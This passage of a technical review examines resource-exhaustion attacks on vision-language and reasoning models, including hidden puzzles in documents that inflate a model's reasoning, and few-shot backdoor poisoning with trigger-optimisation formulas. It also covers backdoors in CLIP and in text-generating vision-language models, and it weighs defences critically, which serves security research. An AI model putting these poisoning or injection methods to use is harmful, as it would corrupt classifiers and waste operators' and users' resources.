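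The simplest defence is to cap the number of tokens in an answer, but Gao and colleagues call this infeasible because honest users need answers of very different lengths. When they asked MiniGPT-4 to describe a picture in one sentence, it wrote 10 tokens. When they asked for details, it wrote 223 for one picture and 552 for another. A low cap would cut off the detailed descriptions, so operators set a high one, and a verbose image can then use up much of it. They also say that operators keep raising their caps as models improve, citing 8,192 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo. Wang, Fan and colleagues give about 65,000 for the more recent Gemini 3.0 Pro.

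Their own measurements on BLIP-2 make caps look more useful than this argument suggests:

| Cap (tokens) | Average answer to a verbose image | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 61.55 | 90.53 |
| 256 | 109.13 | 163.74 |
| 512 | 226.72 | 321.59 |
| 1,024 | 417.66 | 586.40 |

At every cap, the average answer to a verbose image used between 41% and 48% of the allowed tokens, so the damage shrinks almost in proportion to the cap. Reducing the cap from 1,024 to 128 removes about 87% of the wasted energy. It would barely affect honest users of this captioning service, since ordinary captions average about eight tokens. But even at the lowest cap, answers to verbose images are nearly eight times the normal length.

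The objection is stronger for a general assistant, which may have to write a caption for one user and a long report for the next. Such a service could set the cap according to the request, but an attacker can also ask for a long report. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a cap that the server enforces is the only kind of control that guarantees an upper bound. Asking or training a model to be brief only lowers the average length. An enforced cap also doesn't rely on a detector that an attacker could fool. According to both the survey and Gao's team, caps can cut off long but legitimate answers. Because a cap on each answer doesn't limit the number of requests, an operator would also need a total budget for each user.

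### Other defences

*ChronoPatch* tested several defences meant to spare honest users. Because its attack tends to make models repeat themselves, one defence was a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens the model has already used. The penalty shortened attacked answers by 45% on Qwen3-VL and 66% on InternVL3. It also changed 94 of 100 ordinary answers on Qwen3-VL and 51 of 100 on InternVL3, though their average length changed little. Stopping an answer when its recent text became too repetitive shortened attacked answers by only 27% and 36%, respectively.

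Altering the image before the model sees it also weakened the attack. Without a defence, the attack lengthened Qwen3-VL's answers by 110.68% in this test (132.53% in the paper's main results). JPEG compression reduced the increase to 59%, and storing the image with fewer distinct colour values reduced it to 45%. An attacker who expected such a step could allow for it while optimising the image, though the team didn't test this. Because these defences only partly work, an attacker could also re-save an image to avoid duplicate detection and keep roughly half of its effect.

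The survey also describes PD3F, a system that manages the service's load instead of the input image. It schedules requests by their expected resource use and ends excessive answers early. Its developers report that, across six language models, it increased the capacity available to users during an attack by up to 500%.

### Attacks on hidden reasoning

Many newer models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, often without showing it to the user. An attacker can lengthen this reasoning while the visible answer stays short and correct. In OverThink, one of the attacks the survey covers, the attacker hides irrelevant puzzles in a web page or document that the model will read. The model works through them before answering the user's question, which can increase its reasoning by up to 46 times. The attacker never has to send the model a request, and whoever asked the question pays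 for the extra reasoning. Another attack, ReasoningBomb, uses prompts that made models produce an average of 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as many as ordinary prompts. In its developers' tests, it also evaded detectors more than 98% of the time.

These attacks use text, but images can contain text too. *ChronoPatch* cites a 2026 attack in which text placed in a scene makes a robot's vision-language model reason for too long. A verbose image has to make the visible answer long, which a user or a simple filter may notice. Hidden reasoning adds work without lengthening the visible answer, so a token cap protects the operator only if it also counts reasoning tokens. Such a cap is harder to set because difficult questions can need a lot of reasoning.

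OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes advice on software security, now covers this wider problem in a category called "unbounded consumption". The category includes any request that makes a model use far more resources than the operator planned for, whether it is a picture, a prompt or a document.

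## Backdoors planted through a handful of training images

To study backdoors, Liu and colleagues mostly use 5-way 5-shot tasks, in which the model gets five labelled images from each of five classes. These 25 images form the support set. The model then has to sort new images into the same five classes, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

Most of the experiments use miniImageNet, a collection of 100 classes with 600 images each. The team used 64 classes to pre-train the network that the developer starts from, 16 to choose its best version and the remaining 20 to run the tests. The pre-trained network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features, and similar images usually get similar features.

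The team attacked three well-known ways of learning from a support set. Baseline++ trains a new final layer on top of the features. MAML prepares the whole network in advance so that it can adapt to new classes in a few training steps. ProtoNet averages the features of each class's support images, without training on them, and assigns a new picture to the class with the nearest average.

### Where the poisoned images come from

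Liu and colleagues point out that developers can download a clean pre-trained network from a reputable publisher, but images of the new classes may be much harder to find, especially when they show rare species or diseases or are restricted by privacy or copyright. A developer may therefore settle for pictures from an untrusted source despite knowing the risk.

The same technique has a benign use. The owner of a photograph collection could plant a backdoor in it before publishing it. If somebody else's classifier later responded to the trigger, the owner would have evidence that its developer had trained on the collection without permission. The team mentions this possibility but doesn't test it.

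Liu and colleagues present their work as the first on backdoors in few-shot learning, which is slightly overstated. Kato, Takahashi and Suzuki had already studied the problem for methods of the same general type as MAML in *Backdoor poisoning attacks against few-shot classifiers based on meta-learning* (2023).

### Why older attacks struggle

The team first tried six known attacks. Four (BadNet, Blended, Refool and WaNet) add a trigger to pictures from other classes and relabel them as the target class, the one the attacker wants the model to report. The other two, Label-Consistent and TUAP, add the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct.

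An attacker usually alters less than 10% of the images in an ordinary training set, but in a 5-way 5-shot task, altering just one image per class alters 20%. When the team poisoned few images, the model learned the classes but not the trigger, and when they poisoned more, it learned the trigger but classified images less accurately. WaNet, for example, reached an attack success rate of 59.7% on Baseline++, but benign accuracy fell to 46.2%, from 71.4% for a clean model.

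Liu and colleagues trace the problem to the pre-trained network's features, which are much the same for a picture with or without one of these triggers. A few examples aren't enough to teach the model the difference. The older attacks are also easy to spot, because a developer can look through 25 pictures one by one and notice a wolf labeled "bowl" or a strange patch that recurs in several pictures of bowls.

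### How the attack works

The new attack has four steps. The attacker first designs a trigger that the pre-trained network treats as very unlike any ordinary picture. Let $f$ be that network, $x$ a picture, $t$ the trigger and $m$ a mask that marks where the trigger goes. The picture with the trigger on it is

$$\tilde{x}=x\odot(1-m)+m\odot t$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the trigger replaces whatever lies under the mask. The attacker looks for the trigger that moves the features furthest, summed over a set of pictures $S$:

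$$t^{*}=\arg\max_{t}\sum_{x\in S} d\big(f(x),f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $d$ is the cosine distance, which measures how far two lists of numbers point in different directions.

In the second step, the attacker perturbs the support images without putting the trigger on any of them. For a picture $x_t$ from the target class, the attacker wants features close to those of the same picture with the trigger:

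$$\min_{\delta_a}\; d\big(f(x_t+\delta_a),f(\tilde{x}_t)\big)+\lambda_1\, d\big(f(x_t+\delta_a),f(x_t)\big)$$

For a picture $x_u$ from any other class, the attacker wants the opposite:

$$\max_{\delta_r}\; d\big(f(x_u+\delta_r),f(\tilde{x}_u)\big)-\lambda_2\, d\big(f(x_u+\delta_r),f(x_u)\big)$$

Both perturbations stay within 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, the same limit as for verbose images. The terms weighted by $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ keep the features close to their original values, so the model can still learn what the classes look like. These weights balance attack success against benign accuracy. Across the values the team tried on Baseline++, results ranged from 82.1% success with 67.1% benign accuracy to 94.4% success with 63.1% benign accuracy.

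The victim then trains on the perturbed set. Every label is correct, and the pictures of bowls and wolves look ordinary to a person. But if "bowl" is the target class, the bowls' features are now closer to the trigger's, and the other classes' features are further from it. The classifier therefore learns a boundary that puts the trigger on the same side as the bowls.

Finally, the attacker pastes the trigger onto a new picture, and the model classifies it as a bowl. The attack is hidden during training, but at this point the trigger is visible as a square of 16 by 16 pixels on an image of 84 by 84, about 3.6% of the area. A 6 by 6 square worked only 36.6% of the time, while a 26 by 26 square, nearly a tenth of the picture, worked 99.1% of the time.

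### Results on miniImageNet

The table compares the new attack with the most successful older one for each learning method. All figures are percentages.

| Learning method | Accuracy of clean model | New attack: success | New attack: benign accuracy | Best older attack: success | Best older attack: benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline++ | 71.4 | 89.1 | 65.5 | 69.8 (Refool) | 65.3 |
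| MAML | 65.2 | 81.2 | 63.6 | 77.1 (TUAP) | 58.6 |
| ProtoNet | 69.9 | 60.1 | 61.6 | 21.1 (Blended) | 50.5 |

With five classes, even a clean model assigned 17–19% of the images with the trigger to the target class, about the rate expected by chance. Against that baseline, the older attacks had almost no effect on ProtoNet, while the new one clearly worked. On MAML, however, TUAP came within about four percentage points of the new attack, although it left a visible pattern in the training images and had lower benign accuracy. It is therefore an exaggeration to say that existing attacks simply fail in few-shot learning.

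The team also attacked six other few-shot methods, with success rates between 60.4% and 87.3%. Benign accuracy fell by more than 11 points for four of the six, including LEO, where it fell from 69.3% to 53.9%, though the team describes benign accuracy as good. A developer might still not notice the drop, because they would have no clean support set for comparison and probably few images left for testing.

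Even with one image per class, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time. The success rate rose with more images and levelled off above about 15 per class.

### The test on CLIP

The attack worked even better on CLIP's image encoders. It succeeded 81.8% and 94.4% of the time on two ResNets, an older design, and 99.8% and 99.9% of the time on two vision transformers, a newer one. Benign accuracy ranged from 86.6% to 95.9%, but the paper gives no accuracy for clean CLIP models, so we don't know how much the attack reduced it. For a very rough comparison, *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports 82–98% for several clean CLIP classifiers on a similar collection, with ten images per class.

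Liu and colleagues suggest that CLIP separates classes more clearly, which makes it easier to find a trigger far from all of them. If so, better encoders would be easier to attack in this way. The four results only partly fit this explanation, since the ResNet encoder with the higher benign accuracy was harder to attack.

The CLIP test also provides little evidence about vision-language models. Many of them contain a CLIP encoder, but in the usual set-up the poisoned images train only a small classifier on top of it, so they don't affect the encoder or any other system that uses it.

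### Tests of resistance

To see whether further training would remove the backdoor, the team fine-tuned the model on clean images. After ten rounds with clean versions of the original support images, the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time. But a developer who had those images wouldn't have needed the poisoned ones. In a more realistic test with images from another dataset, the success rate dropped sharply after one round but was 77.5% after ten.

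The attack also got past Neural Cleanse, an older detector. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that would make the model assign any picture to that class. A class that needs an unusually small patch is suspicious, and an anomaly index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor. The new attack passed with a score of 0.67, as did WaNet with 1.04, while BadNet scored more than 4. With five classes, the detector had only five patches to compare.

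Changing the brightness, contrast, saturation or hue of the images lowered the attack's success rate by at most about one point. These are mild changes, and the team didn't test JPEG compression, which roughly halved the *ChronoPatch* attack's effect on answer length.

### What the attacker must know and control

The main results depend on the attacker having the victim's pre-trained network. When Liu and colleagues built the poisoned images on one network and trained a different one on them, the attack's success rate fell to about 20%, which is chance level. Building the images on several networks at once raised it to just over 40%. They acknowledge this as a significant limitation.

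The severity of this limitation depends on which encoder the victim chooses. Many developers use the same few public encoders, including CLIP's, so an attacker might guess correctly. But a developer who suspected the images could switch to a different encoder, which would probably remove most of the effect. A data thief could do the same, so the proposed copyright check would be unreliable unless the owner knew which encoder the thief was using.

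The attacker also perturbs every support image. Success on Baseline++ fell from 89.1% to 54.0% when the attacker perturbed only the target class, and to 73.8% when the attacker perturbed only the other four classes. The other classes may matter more because they make up 20 of the 25 images. A developer who collected the pictures from several independent sources would therefore be harder to attack than one who downloaded a ready-made set.

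### Gu's other work on backdoors

Gu has worked on both attacks and defences. In *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023) attacked programs that label every pixel of a street scene. After they poisoned about 7% of the training images, a small Hello Kitty picture elsewhere in the scene made a program label about 95% of car pixels as something else, usually road. With a printed trigger in outdoor videos, the figure was 60–64%. The attacker had to alter roughly 200 of the 2,975 training images, compared with all 25 in the few-shot attack. Dblp also lists Gu as a co-author of *Minimalism is King!* (2024), on backdoor attacks that need less poisoned data.

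*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023), which Gu wrote with Kuofeng Gao and three others, proposes a defence that divides a suspect training set into a clean pool and a polluted pool. It keeps updating the division as the model trains, partly based on the size of the model's error on each image. The defence stopped six attacks in the team's tests. Lan and colleagues explain that defences of this kind look for signs that distinguish poisoned images from clean ones, then handle the two groups separately.

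The splitting defence seems unlikely to work against the few-shot attack, because all 25 images are poisoned, leaving none for the clean pool. Ignoring suspicious labels wouldn't help, since the labels are correct and the problem is in the pixels. A defence might separate the target class from the others, whose perturbations push in the opposite direction, but discarding the target class would leave the developer with no examples of it. Liu and colleagues cite the splitting defence but report no test of it, so this argument is unconfirmed.

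Later defences face the same difficulty. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) relies on models learning poisoned images early in training, through a shortcut. It reduced the attack success rate to 0.01% even for an attack designed to defeat it, so separating poisoned images from clean ones can work very well when the training set contains enough clean images for contrast. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) needs a small set of images verified as clean. In few-shot learning, a set that small might be all the training data the developer needs.

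The problem also affects text models. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* describes a defence that uses the few training examples as its reference for normal data. An attacker who altered all of those examples would also corrupt the reference.

### A guarantee for a few poisoned images

Lai and colleagues instead limit the influence of any single support image. Their classifier measures the distance from a new image to each support image of a class, discards the largest and smallest distances, and adds up the rest. It also uses the class's name, which CLIP's text encoder can compare with the images. The team calculates the exact limit on how far a few poisoned images can move the result.

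They tested this with five classes and ten images of each. On CIFAR-FS, a collection of small photographs, the classifier labeled 96% of test pictures correctly with a guarantee that no change to any three of the 50 support images could alter the answer. With five poisoned images, that share was zero. If each class has $K$ images and the classifier discards the $M$ smallest and $M$ largest distances, no guarantee is possible once an attacker has poisoned more than $K-M-1$ images of one class. The few-shot attack poisons all $K$. Lai and colleagues didn't test that attack, and it might still fail without a guarantee against it.

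One version of their method allows for more poisoned images by assuming that each changes only slightly. On tieredImageNet it still gave correct, guaranteed answers for 28% of test pictures with nine poisoned images. But the total change to each image, measured as the square root of the summed squares of its pixel changes, could be no more than 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the few-shot attack allows a total change of up to

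$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{84\times 84\times 3}\approx 4.6$$

This is about 46 times the limit, so the guarantee wouldn't cover it.

### When someone else trains the model

Some organisations pay a company to adapt CLIP for them, and a dishonest company can plant a backdoor directly. BadCLIP, which *SABRE-FL* (2025) credits to Bai and colleagues, does this during prompt tuning. In this version of prompt tuning, the trainer leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged and trains a small extra network that adjusts the wording CLIP associates with each class. The attack succeeds more than 99% of the time, and its trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture that people can't easily see even during use. Unlike Liu's attacker, who only supplies images, this attacker needs full control of the training.

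In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) built a detector for such models. For each class, it searches for a faint pattern that makes the model assign unrelated pictures to that class, and it flags any class for which this is unusually easy. It classified 47 of 50 models correctly. Neural Cleanse did no better than chance at telling clean models from backdoored ones, because it searches for small patches instead of faint patterns. Further training with the patterns the new detector found reduced the backdoors' success rate to below 10%.

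The detector might not work on a 5-way task without changes. Jindal and colleagues compared 50 classes, and their default rule flags a model if one class scores at least two standard deviations above the average. With only five classes, no score can be more than two standard deviations above the average, so the rule would almost never flag a model. An auditor would have to set a different threshold.

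The pre-trained network may also contain a backdoor. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) deals with backdoors in CLIP's image encoder, where a trigger moves any picture's features close to those of the attacker's chosen caption. Developers typically reuse such encoders unchanged in other systems, including vision-language models. An attacker who distributed a backdoored encoder wouldn't need to alter the support images, and the backdoor could affect many systems instead of one small classifier.

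### Backdoors in models that write text

Other researchers have planted backdoors in vision-language models, where the attacker's target can be a piece of text instead of a class. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes TrojVLM, which makes a model insert the attacker's text into an otherwise faithful answer. A second method, VLOOD, does this without access to the model's original training data. *FreqDoor* (2026) hides the trigger in an image's frequencies, the fine and coarse patterns that make it up, and targets captioning and question answering on BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and LLaVA.

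*CBV* (2026) most resembles the few-shot attack, because its poisoned training images are paired with text that matches them. It makes these images with diffusion models, a kind of image generator. On four models, including Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, it worked about as well as attacks that use mismatched text. Correct labels therefore don't protect vision-language models either.

Even when the training images are well hidden, a backdoor's outputs can reveal it. *Phantasia* (2026) argues that researchers have greatly overestimated the stealth of existing backdoors in vision-language models, since a trigger that always produces the same text gives defenders a pattern to look for. Its own attack avoids this by varying the answer to suit the picture. The few-shot attack has a similar weakness to the existing backdoors, because its trigger always leads to the same class. Liu and colleagues didn't test it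 against a defence that looks for such fixed responses.
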